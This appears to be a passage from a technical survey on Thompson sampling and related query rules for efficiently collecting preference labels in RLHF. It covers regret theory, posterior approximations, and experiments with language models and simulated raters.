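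They then used the epinets to search 46,000 molecules for ones that block EGFR, a protein targeted by cancer drugs. The epinet with the pretrained prior matched the best molecule found by a greedy method in a fifth as many rounds. About 13,000 of the molecules had real measurements. The rest were decoys whose values came from a Gaussian process, which probably favoured this prior. But the method also needed up to ten times fewer rounds on a company's collection of real molecules.

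*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) reports more mixed results. It adds epinets to generative flow networks, which build objects step by step and aim to produce each with probability proportional to its reward. On an 8 × 8 grid with very sparse rewards, the epinet learned the target distribution better than both the standard method and an ensemble. On a 16 × 16 grid with a limited number of trials, it did about as badly as the standard method. A variant that used one randomly chosen prior network at a time, instead of a weighted mixture, found all four high-reward regions. The design of the prior part mattered a great deal in both studies, and a standard epinet may need changes before it explores well in a new domain.

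## Thompson sampling from preference comparisons

In the earlier sections, the learner observed a numerical reward after each action. In RLHF, it proposes two responses and observes only which one the rater prefers. It can still draw hypotheses from a posterior, but it has to choose two actions per round, and the posterior is harder to compute.

### What changes with comparisons

Preference labels reveal only differences in reward, so some uncertainty about individual rewards remains however many labels are collected. Suppose the rewards of two responses have independent standard normal priors. Even if labels reveal the exact difference between the rewards, their sum is as uncertain as before, and each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71. A learner that explored wherever a single reward looked uncertain would keep returning to this pair. Thompson sampling would not, because the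 difference is the same in every posterior draw, so the same response always has the higher reward.

Both responses count towards regret. If y<sub>t</sub>* is the best response to prompt x<sub>t</sub>, and the learner shows y<sub>t</sub>¹ and y<sub>t</sub>², then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r(x_t,y_t^*) - \tfrac12\big(r(x_t,y_t^1)+r(x_t,y_t^2)\big)\Big].$$

Some papers add the two losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the total.

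Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0. Comparing the two incurs a regret of 0.5 and gives an informative label. Comparing either response with itself gives an uninformative label, because the rater chooses at random. The regret from a self-comparison is 0 for the best response and 1 for the worse one. To keep regret low, a learner must eventually compare the best response with itself, without getting stuck comparing a worse one with itself.

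### Double Thompson sampling

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of A arms in each round, and arm i beats arm j with an unknown probability p<sub>ij</sub>. The arms need not have rewards, and preferences can be circular, with arm 1 usually beating arm 2, arm 2 beating arm 3 and arm 3 beating arm 1. A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. If there isn't one, the learner can look for a Copeland winner, an arm that beats the largest number of others.

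Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a beta posterior for each pair of arms, based on how often each has beaten the other. In each round, the learner

1. rules out arms that are unlikely to be a Copeland winner, using upper confidence limits on the win probabilities,
2. draws a win probability for every pair and picks the remaining arm that beats the most others in this draw,
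3. draws new probabilities of beating that arm and picks the arm with the highest one, excluding arms that almost certainly beat it, and
4. compares the two arms and updates the counts.

In step 3, the probability that the arm already chosen beats itself is exactly 1/2, so the learner compares it with itself only when no eligible rival has a drawn probability above 1/2 of beating it. These self-comparisons become common once the learner is confident that it has found the winner.

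Wu and Liu use an extreme example to show why the learner needs step 1. Arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, and arm 2 always beats every arm except arm 1. In a typical draw, arm 1 beats only about half of its rivals and arm 2 beats nearly all of them, so without step 1 the learner would keep picking arm 2 first. With step 1, it eventually has enough comparisons between the two to rule out arm 2. Wu and Liu found that this step rarely eliminated any arms in most practical settings.

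They measured regret by how many rivals the chosen arms beat, since there are no rewards. They proved a frequentist regret bound of order A² log T if no two arms are exactly tied. With a Condorcet winner and a further condition that rules out certain ties, the bound improves to A log T + A² log log T. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that breaking ties at random makes the algorithm explore all potential winners, so its regret grows with their number. A variant that breaks ties by estimated regret avoids much of this in practice. In a test with five search-ranking methods and no Condorcet winner, the variant had less than a tenth of the regret of an earlier optimistic algorithm.

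### The version for reward models

Keeping separate counts for every pair of responses is impractical for language models. A hundred responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and the next prompt has a hundred new responses. A reward model shares information between prompts, but it cannot represent circular preferences.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) uses a simpler form of double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network as the reward model. The language model generates N candidate responses. The learner draws one reward function and picks the candidate with the highest reward. It then draws more reward functions until one gives a different candidate the highest reward, and picks that candidate as the second response. If a fixed number of attempts fail, it picks the second response at random.

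If one response is best with posterior probability 0.95, two independent draws agree about 90 percent of the time, and those comparisons produce no information. The simpler form, which requires two different responses, gets a useful label every time, but it never stops showing a second response. If that response is worse by g, regret grows linearly, by g/2 per round, even after the learner has identified the best response with certainty. This hardly matters when the developer has hired raters to label responses, but it does when users make the comparisons.

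### Comparing whole episodes

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei et al., 2019) extends PSRL to comparisons. In each round, the learner draws two models of the environment, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards, and follows each model's optimal policy for one episode. A user then says which of the two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better.

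The user gives one label for two whole episodes, so the learner has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Let the vector x<sub>i</sub> record how often trajectory i visits each state-action pair, and let the vector r contain the unknown rewards. The total reward is then r·x<sub>i</sub>. Novoseller and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{trajectory 2 preferred}) = \tfrac12 + r\cdot(x_2-x_1).$$

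Because this rule is linear, Bayesian linear regression gives a normal distribution for r. The method widens this distribution as in linear Thompson sampling.

They proved that Bayesian regret asymptotically grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where T is the number of time steps. The bound has no factor for the length of an episode because the linear rule requires the total rewards of any two trajectories to differ by at most 1/2. The proof first shows that both sampled policies converge to the best one. It then bounds the squared regret per unit of information gained about the best policy. The result does not say how many episodes the learner needs before the bound applies.

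Standard proofs for linear bandits fail here because they assume that any action incurring regret also provides information about its own reward. If two bad trajectories have nearly identical visit counts, both incur regret, but comparing them provides almost no information about their rewards. In simulations on RiverSwim, random environments and a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, the method was competitive with PSRL, even though PSRL observed the numerical rewards.

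### The Bradley-Terry posterior

The linear rule is convenient, but most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features with a standard normal prior on the weights w. For label i, let x<sub>i</sub> now be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The posterior after n labels is

$$p(w \mid \text{labels}) \propto e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_i\cdot w}}.$$

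With normal noise, each observation adds a quadratic function of w to the log density, so the posterior stays normal. Each preference label instead adds −log(1 + e<sup>−x<sub>i</sub>·w</sup>), which is nearly flat on one side and nearly a straight line on the other, so the posterior has no standard formula.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Its accuracy depends on the data, even with only one feature and one label:

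| Feature difference x | Distribution | Mean of w | Standard deviation | Probability that w < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 10 | exact | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.055 |
| 10 | Laplace | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

A negative w means the rejected response was better. When x is 10, the exact posterior drops steeply near zero and has a long right tail, which a normal distribution cannot match. A learner using the Laplace approximation would favour the rejected response in 24 percent of draws, compared with 5.5 percent under the exact posterior. With many informative labels in every direction, the posterior becomes closer to normal and this error shrinks.

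An ensemble is also approximate, because the proof that perturbed fits are posterior draws relies on squared error. Langevin sampling works well here because the posterior has only one peak, but it may have more than one when a neural network computes the reward, as in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024).

### Why regret bounds use a second policy

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) adapts the posterior-sampling identity to preference comparisons. In the original identity, PSRL's expected regret equals the expected amount by which the sampled model M<sub>t</sub> overstates the value of its own policy π<sub>t</sub>. Preference labels cannot directly correct this overstatement because they provide information only about differences in reward.

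The solution is to compare π<sub>t</sub> with a policy π′ that does not depend on the current draw. Given the history, M<sub>t</sub> and the true model M* have the same distribution, so on average they assign the same value to π′. Subtracting these values gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_{M_t}^{\pi_t}-V_{M_t}^{\pi'}\big)-\big(V_{M^*}^{\pi_t}-V_{M^*}^{\pi'}\big)\Big].$$

Regret is now the error in a predicted difference between two policies, and labels can correct that error. Wu and Sun use the previous episode's policy as π′, but a policy from a second, independent draw would satisfy the same identity. The argument relies on exact sampling twice, once for the value of π<sub>t</sub> and once for the value of π′, so a total variation error of ε can add as much as Hε each time.

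### General function approximation

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply this approach to action-value functions. As Russo pointed out, a value function alone does not determine the probability of the data. Feng and Fu therefore assume that the transition probabilities are known, so that the action values determine the reward at each step, and the rewards determine the probability of each preference label. This assumption holds for a single response from a language model, because each new state is the text so far plus the next token.

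In each episode, the learner draws an action-value function from the posterior and runs its greedy policy alongside the previous episode's policy. Bayesian regret is the expected total loss of both policies, averaged over a known prior on value functions. The theorem requires two properties of the function class:

- Realizability: every value function that the prior considers possible belongs to the class.
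- Completeness: if the learner takes any function in the class as the value of the next step and computes the value one step earlier, the result is also in the class. The class must also contain the averages that arise from posteriors.

The regret bound after T episodes is of order

$$\kappa H\sqrt{d_{BE}\,T\log N}.$$

N measures the size of the class. The Bellman eluder dimension d<sub>BE</sub> measures roughly how often the learner can encounter a situation where its value estimates are wrong even though they fit all earlier situations. If values are linear in d features, d<sub>BE</sub> and log N are both about d, and the bound becomes κHd√T.

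The constant κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and Sun give the correct value, 2 + e<sup>H</sup> + e<sup>−H</sup>, when total rewards differ by up to H. For H = 10, κ is about 22,000, and with ten features the linear bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 12 billion episodes, even ignoring the theorem's other constants. Feng and Fu give κ as 2, which cannot be right because the curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ must be at least 4.

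Feng and Fu acknowledge that a finite class may lead to linear regret. T labels can produce 2<sup>T</sup> different datasets, each with its own posterior, so completing the class can make log N proportional to T. Feng and Fu's proof also treats a posterior draw as if it were the maximum-likelihood estimate, although the two generally differ.

### Methods that avoid the exact posterior

Wu and Sun's Thompson sampling algorithm also needs exact posterior draws, of both rewards and transitions. They suggest bootstrapping as a practical substitute, but their theorem does not cover it. They also designed a randomised algorithm for linear Markov decision processes that needs no posterior. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adds Gaussian noise scaled to the uncertainty about reward differences, and computes values by a form of RLSVI. With Bradley-Terry labels and finitely many actions, it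 runs in polynomial time, and its worst-case regret grows like √T.

The other factors in the bound are very large. With ten features and ten steps, one term exceeds 10<sup>14</sup> before multiplying by constants, while an episode can add at most 20 to the regret.

Both algorithms collect a label only if randomly drawn reward models disagree enough about the two trajectories. If regret over T episodes grows like T<sup>1−β</sup>, for β up to 1/2, the number of labels grows like T<sup>2β</sup>, and no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T. Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, β = 1/4 gives 1,000 labels and a regret of about 32,000. With β = 1/2, regret falls to 1,000, but every episode needs a label.

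In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) study single responses whose rewards are linear in d features. Their algorithm draws two reward functions independently from a posterior with a Feel-Good bonus, which gives more weight to reward functions whose best response is much better than the opponent's. They prove a worst-case regret bound of order d√T over T rounds, which no algorithm can improve on except by constants and logarithms. The bound's constant factor includes e<sup>B</sup>, where B is the largest possible reward. For B = 1, five features and 2,500 rounds, the bound exceeds 50,000, ten times the maximum possible regret.

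The theorem assumes exact posterior samples, but the experiments approximated them with Langevin steps. The method had much lower regret than optimistic algorithms and performed well even without the bonus. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) found that, for ordinary rewards, larger bonuses helped when posterior samples were accurate and hurt when sampling noise dominated.

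| Algorithm | Kind of regret | What the theorem assumes about draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Liu | frequentist | exact, from beta posteriors |
| Novoseller and colleagues | Bayesian, asymptotic | exact, from a widened normal distribution |
| Wu and Sun, Thompson sampling | Bayesian | exact, from the posterior |
| Wu and Sun, added noise | frequentist | normal noise around a fitted model |
| Li and colleagues | frequentist | exact, from a posterior with a bonus |
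| Feng and Fu | Bayesian | exact, from the posterior |

### Three goals of preference collection

Low regret during data collection matters when people have to use the responses they compare. Thompson sampling is designed to keep this regret low, which requires that it can eventually show the best response as both options in a comparison.

**A good final policy** matters more when paid raters do the comparing. Low regret also helps, because it guarantees a good policy on average. But a learner judged only on its final policy can show raters worse responses if the labels are informative.

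*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) analyses this goal. Its algorithm collects comparisons from two posterior draws per episode, like dueling posterior sampling, but uses Bradley-Terry labels and starts from an existing set of comparisons. At the end, it returns the best policy under the most probable model. The bound on that policy's shortfall falls roughly as 1/√K over K episodes. The bound also depends on the probability that a policy learned from the existing comparisons alone would be more than ε worse than the best policy. When ε is small, cutting that probability to a quarter halves the bound. The analysis uses exact posteriors, while the practical version approximates them.

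**An accurate reward model** requires different comparisons. Suppose four responses have independent normal posteriors for their rewards:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across posterior draws. Here it picks responses 3 and 4, whose preference probability has a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for responses 1 and 2. But the chance that response 3 or 4 is the best of the four is only about 0.2 percent, so double Thompson sampling would almost always compare responses 1 and 2.

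As Dwaracherla and colleagues point out, infomax may use labels on responses that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. Those labels are wasted if the developer only wants good responses, but not if the reward model also has to score bad ones accurately, for example to filter training data.

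## Experiments on collecting preferences for language models

Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested posterior-based collection of preferences on language models. All three replaced the human rater with a simulated one, usually a reward model that scores both responses and picks a winner. In the basic loop they share, the language model generates several candidate responses to a prompt, a query rule picks two, the simulated rater labels the pair, and the learner updates its reward model. The studies found large reductions in the number of labels needed, but their results differ on which query rule is best.

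### Four query rules compared

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, using Google's small language model Gemini Nano. Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, drawn from a public set of requests for help. The reward model was a small network, called a head, on top of Gemini Nano's last layer. To represent uncertainty, the learner kept an ensemble of ten heads, with a penalty for moving away from their random initial weights. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices. It sampled each winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The resulting labels updated only the heads, not Gemini Nano itself.

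The experiment compared four query rules:

- Passive collection takes two different responses straight from the language model, as standard RLHF does.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model r with no measure of uncertainty. It picks two different candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>r(x,y)/τ</sup>. A low temperature τ favours the candidates with the highest scores, and a very high one makes the rule equivalent to passive collection.
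- Infomax picks the pair with the most uncertain preference probability, here estimated from 30 random draws from the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the simpler form from the previous section, with up to 30 attempts to find a different second response.

If z is the index of the head, infomax chooses

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

The learner updated its reward model after every 32 labels. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues gave it 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, it chose the highest-scoring of 100 candidate responses, and the simulated rater gave the probability that it would prefer that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

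Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. The saving appeared to grow with the number of labels, although Dwaracherla and colleagues call this trend inconclusive. Boltzmann exploration, which worked best at low temperatures, was the best of the rules they tried that ignore uncertainty, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept requesting labels for responses already known to be poor.

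Better average predictions are unlikely to explain the gap between double Thompson sampling, which used an ensemble of ten heads, and Boltzmann exploration, which used a single reward model. After training on 40,000 labels, the ensemble and the single model had similar marginal log-loss, which means they predicted individual labels about equally well. The ensemble was much better on dyadic joint log-loss, the score for groups of labels on two repeated inputs. Infomax used the same kind of ensemble as double Thompson sampling, so apart from separate tuning, the gap between those two rules must come from the pairs they chose.

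One prompt in the study shows how estimating uncertainty can help. The simulated rater preferred response A to response B with probability 0.575. Detecting so small a preference at two standard errors would take about 180 labels if they were all for this pair. Double Thompson sampling's reward model at times predicted that B was better, but its range of two standard deviations always included the possibility that A was. After 40,000 labels it favoured A, whereas Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring B.

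Larger ensembles improved double Thompson sampling only up to about ten heads. The win rates of all four rules appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The fixed language model is another limit, because choosing among 100 candidates cannot produce a response that Gemini Nano would almost never write.

### Updating the language model during collection

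Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, removed that second limit by training the language model as the labels arrived. For each prompt, their agent, SEA,

1. generates 20 candidates with the current language model,
2. draws one of 20 reward heads at random and takes its favourite as the first response,
3. takes as the second response the candidate whose preference probability against the first varies most across the heads, and
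4. uses the rater's label to update both the heads and the language model.

Step 3 combines Thompson sampling with infomax and is meant for paid raters. If users compare the responses instead, SEA uses double Thompson sampling.

After the first 1,000 labels, SEA also trains the language model on pairs that randomly chosen heads have labelled. These make up about 30 percent of the language model's training data and require no human effort. The heads learn only from the rater's labels.

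Liu and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 labels. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two similar methods. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. To simulate the rater, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always preferred the response it scored higher.

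SEA had higher win rates than offline training and passive online training at every model size and with all three training methods. With DPO, it needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as passive online training to reach the same win rate. It also beat two other exploration methods:

- Active preference learning (APL) selects pairs using the rewards implied by the language model's own probabilities. It saved many labels with the smallest model, but was about as good as passive online training with the largest.
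- Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss. It gave a small improvement with the smallest model but fell short with the larger ones.

SEA's saving comes only partly from its choice of pairs. In tests with the smallest model, choosing better pairs improved the win rate, and training on the heads' own labels improved it further. A version that kept the language model fixed, as the experiment with Gemini Nano did, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

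Liu and colleagues also compared three query rules on two measures: the quality of the responses shown to the rater during collection, and the quality of the trained model's responses to new prompts. The table ranks the rules from 1 (best) to 3:

| Query rule | Responses shown to the rater | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 1 | 3 |
| One posterior draw, then the most uncertain opponent | 2 | 1 |
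| Most uncertain pair | 3 | 2 |

This is the trade-off from the previous section between low regret and a good final policy. Double Thompson sampling chose two good responses, which is what users would want. But DPO learns little from two similar responses, because the changes from raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other mostly cancel.

Liu and colleagues' "most uncertain pair" rule is close to infomax, but it maximises the variance of the difference in reward, while infomax maximises the variance of the preference probability. Suppose the heads' reward differences have mean 6 and standard deviation 2 for one pair, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for another. The "most uncertain pair" rule would pick the first pair, although nearly all the heads agree on the winner and the preference probability has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Infomax would pick the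 second pair, for which that standard deviation is about 0.21.

### A tenfold saving over offline RLHF

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several members of the 2024 group reported a larger experiment in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They measured the win rate against the original Gemma model on 1,000 other prompts.

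They compared four systems:

- Offline RLHF collects all labels on responses from the original model, then fits a reward model, then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, using the latest language model to generate new responses but retraining both models from their starting points.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt it generates 16 candidates and asks the rater about two of them at random.
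- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but uses infomax to choose the pair from the 16 candidates.

The information-directed system estimates uncertainty with 100 trained heads, each paired with a fixed random network that serves as its prior function. These networks add less than 5 percent to the model's parameters. A separate head supplies the single reward estimate used to train the language model.

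One prompt was to classify the sentiment of a sentence about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least uncertain comparison was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label would have been nearly useless. Infomax chose "positive" and "Neutral.", which a rater could meaningfully tell apart.

The information-directed system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold saving is the combined effect of several changes:

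**Online updating.** Periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF. Online updating lets the rater compare responses from the improved model instead of the original one. However, offline RLHF trained its language model on random pairs of responses, while online RLHF also used pairs made from the candidates with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. Comparing their results therefore does not isolate the effect of updating more often.

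**The affirmative nudge.** Without this small change to the training rule, the online system's win rate eventually collapsed. For each response y in a pair, training adjusts the probability of y in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

where p is the reward model's predicted preference probability and the small positive constant ε is the nudge. Suppose p is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Without the nudge, the two signals are 0.1 and −0.1. With ε = 0.02, say, they become 0.12 and −0.08, so on balance training reinforces the responses that the model has generated. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoided it, but gave lower win rates than the nudge did.

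**Uncertainty-guided choice.** The information-directed system substantially outperformed online RLHF. This is the clearest evidence that infomax itself helps, because both systems had the nudge and updated equally often. Their main reward heads also differed in form, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex head did not improve the other systems.

They report the saving only for the full system, so the tenfold reduction does not measure the effect of exploration alone. The 2024 studies used stronger or weaker baselines, so their savings are hard to compare with this one. SEA's twofold to fivefold saving, for example, is relative to a method that already updates the language model online.

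### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their system would be worth a billion labels in offline RLHF. This comes from fitting a curve to each system's win rate w after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant a is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50 percent, so that the trained model ties with the original. The constant b determines how quickly the win rate then approaches 100 percent. Setting the two systems' win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match n labels from the information-directed system:

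$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{info}}}\right)^{b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{off}}}.$$

If the saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed system. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 2 would give a 500-fold saving at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 a 71-fold saving.

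The tenfold saving in labels was measured, but the 1,000-fold saving is a guess based on extending both curves beyond the experiment's 200,000 training prompts, which had one label each. The information-directed curve has to be extended at least fivefold to reach a million labels, and the offline curve 5,000-fold to reach a billion. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100 percent. If the information-directed system levelled off earlier, as every system in the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano appeared to, its advantage would be smaller. If offline RLHF levelled off first, it might never match the other system, however many labels it had.

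### Infomax or double Thompson sampling?

The 2026 system relies on infomax, which had fallen far behind double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with double Thompson sampling, so it might have done even better in their system. But the two experiments differ in ways that could have made infomax more effective:

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
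|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 100 | 16 |
| Possible pairs | 4,950 | 120 |
| Reward heads | 10, without separate prior functions | 100, with prior functions |
| Main layers of the reward model | frozen | trained on the labels |
| Language model | fixed | updated after every 64 labels |
| Use of the reward model | picks the best of 100 responses | trains the language model on good and bad responses |

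The larger ensemble could matter because infomax selects for the highest estimated variance, which favours pairs whose variance is overestimated. If the heads' predictions for a pair were independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance estimated from 10 heads would typically be off by 47 percent, compared with 14 percent for 100 heads. The 30 draws in the 2024 version could not fix this, since they came from the same ten heads. Having 4,950 pairs to choose from also gave more chances for a large overestimate.

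Updating the language model may help too, because poor responses become rarer among the candidates and infomax wastes fewer labels on them. Labels on poor responses are also more useful in the 2026 system, which trains the language model partly on the lowest-scoring candidates and so needs to score them accurately. In 2024, the reward model only had to identify the best response.

Another possible reason is an error in the infomax code. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper computes the preference probability as one reward divided by the sum of the two, without the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is probably a misprint, but if the program did the same, the comparison was unfair to infomax.

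Neither paper tests any of these explanations. The simplest check would be to run double Thompson sampling in the 2026 system and then vary the number of candidates and heads.

Two other studies give indirect evidence. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which also updated the language model, choosing the most uncertain pair led to a better trained model than double Thompson sampling did. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared infomax and double Thompson sampling directly. Their candidates came from 30 different language models, and another language model served as the rater. After collecting the labels, they used them to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model:

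| Query rule | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were equally good for training the language model, and both were worse than random pairs. Infomax was clearly better than double Thompson sampling for training the reward model, but no better than random pairs.

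The best rule in the table, double reversed Thompson sampling, compares the favourite under one posterior draw with the least favoured response under another. Melikidze and colleagues attribute its success to the large difference in quality between the two responses, which gives DPO a clear signal. Double Thompson sampling often compared two strong responses instead, and Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for its poor result. But the ranking depends on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, double Thompson sampling and random pairs did much better, though only with large datasets.

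These results suggest that infomax is a reasonable choice for Asghari and colleagues, who use their labels to train a reward model that is then used to train the language model. They do not show that it is the best choice, because Melikidze and colleagues measured uncertainty by the width of a confidence interval instead of a variance, and their candidates varied much more in quality than 16 responses from a single model would.

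Exploration rules that don't use a posterior have had weaker results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of APL on models with up to 7 billion parameters. This version picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are most varied, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. Its win rates were no better than those of random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that APL's advantage disappeared with their largest model. But they are not evidence against Thompson sampling or infomax, because the rule does not use a posterior over reward functions.

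### Simulated raters

A simulated rater makes these experiments affordable, because running four systems on 200,000 prompts each would otherwise require up to 800,000 human labels. It also lets researchers test every query rule with exactly the same rater. But it makes the learner's task easier in several ways.

In all three main studies, the rater that provides the labels also judges the results. If the rater has a quirk, such as a preference for a certain style, a learner that exploits it gets a higher win rate. More efficient exploration might simply find such quirks sooner. Oh and colleagues observed an extreme case when a small, weak reward model served as the rater. Language models often reached win rates above 90 percent while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points, both with random pairs and with APL. The raters in the three main studies were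 much stronger, which reduces the problem but does not rule it out.

The simulated raters in both Google studies also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the same model the learner assumes. Real raters may violate it, and the earlier example with two prices showed that a learner that assumes the wrong likelihood can keep losing reward forever, even with exact posterior draws.

The noise is more realistic, at least in the 2024 study. Its simulated rater gave the same answer twice to the same question about 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a typical preference probability of about 0.75. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that human labellers usually agree 60 to 75 percent of the time. The main rater in Liu and colleagues' study had no noise, so a single label settled even the closest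 comparison. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini as a less predictable rater. SEA still did best, but APL and XPO swapped places, with XPO now beating passive online training and APL eventually falling behind it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without a stable preference, or construct one on the spot. They found that inconsistent answers were biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. More labels from the same people would not correct this bias, so a posterior that treats it as independent noise around a shared reward function would become too confident.

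### Evidence from human labels

None of these studies asked people to label pairs as the learner chose them. The closest substitute is a pool of comparisons that people have already labelled. The learner picks a batch of comparisons from the pool, sees the labels, and then picks the next batch. Melo and colleagues did this with two collections of human judgments, on summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles. Their method combines two scores. One is the information that a label is expected to give about the reward model:

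$$U = \mathcal{H}\big(\bar p\big) - \overline{\mathcal{H}(p_k)},$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is the preference probability predicted by head k, p̄ is the average over the heads, and 𝓗 is the entropy, which is largest for a probability of one half. If two heads predict 0.1 and 0.9, U is 0.37. If both predict 0.5, U is zero, because the heads agree that the outcome is a coin toss. The other score favours prompts unlike those already labelled.

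With this method, the reward model needed 33 percent fewer labels for the Reddit summaries and 68 percent fewer for the news summaries to predict human choices as well as one trained on randomly selected pairs. This 1.5- to 3-fold reduction is much smaller than in Google's simulations. The results are not directly comparable, because a method restricted to existing pairs cannot collect preferences on new responses from an improving language model. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted human choices and did not train a language model with it.

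Their gain depended on choosing varied prompts. They report that Gleave and Irving's earlier attempt, which relied on the uncertainty of a fully trained ensemble, did no better than random selection. They attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and to redundant questions within each batch.

Results with human labels in robotics are mixed too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses simulated labels for robot control, but includes a test with labels from many crowd workers. On some tasks in that test, none of the methods predicted the workers' choices well, and the questions they selected worked no better than random ones. The proposed method assumes a single annotator, and the paper leaves extending it to groups of people with different preferences for future work.

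## How errors in reward uncertainty waste preference labels

Double Thompson sampling and infomax both use an approximate posterior over reward functions to choose which pairs to label. When the approximation is wrong, some labels go to pairs that give the learner little information. The error and the query rule determine which pairs these are.

### Draws that agree too often

Suppose that, given the labels so far, the exact posterior assigns two of 100 candidate responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each of being the best, but a poor approximation assigns A 0.95 and B 0.05. Two independent draws from the exact posterior would select different responses in half of rounds. Draws from the approximation would do so in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of rounds. In the other rounds the learner would compare a response with itself, so with the approximation it would need about five times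 as many rounds to collect the same number of useful labels.

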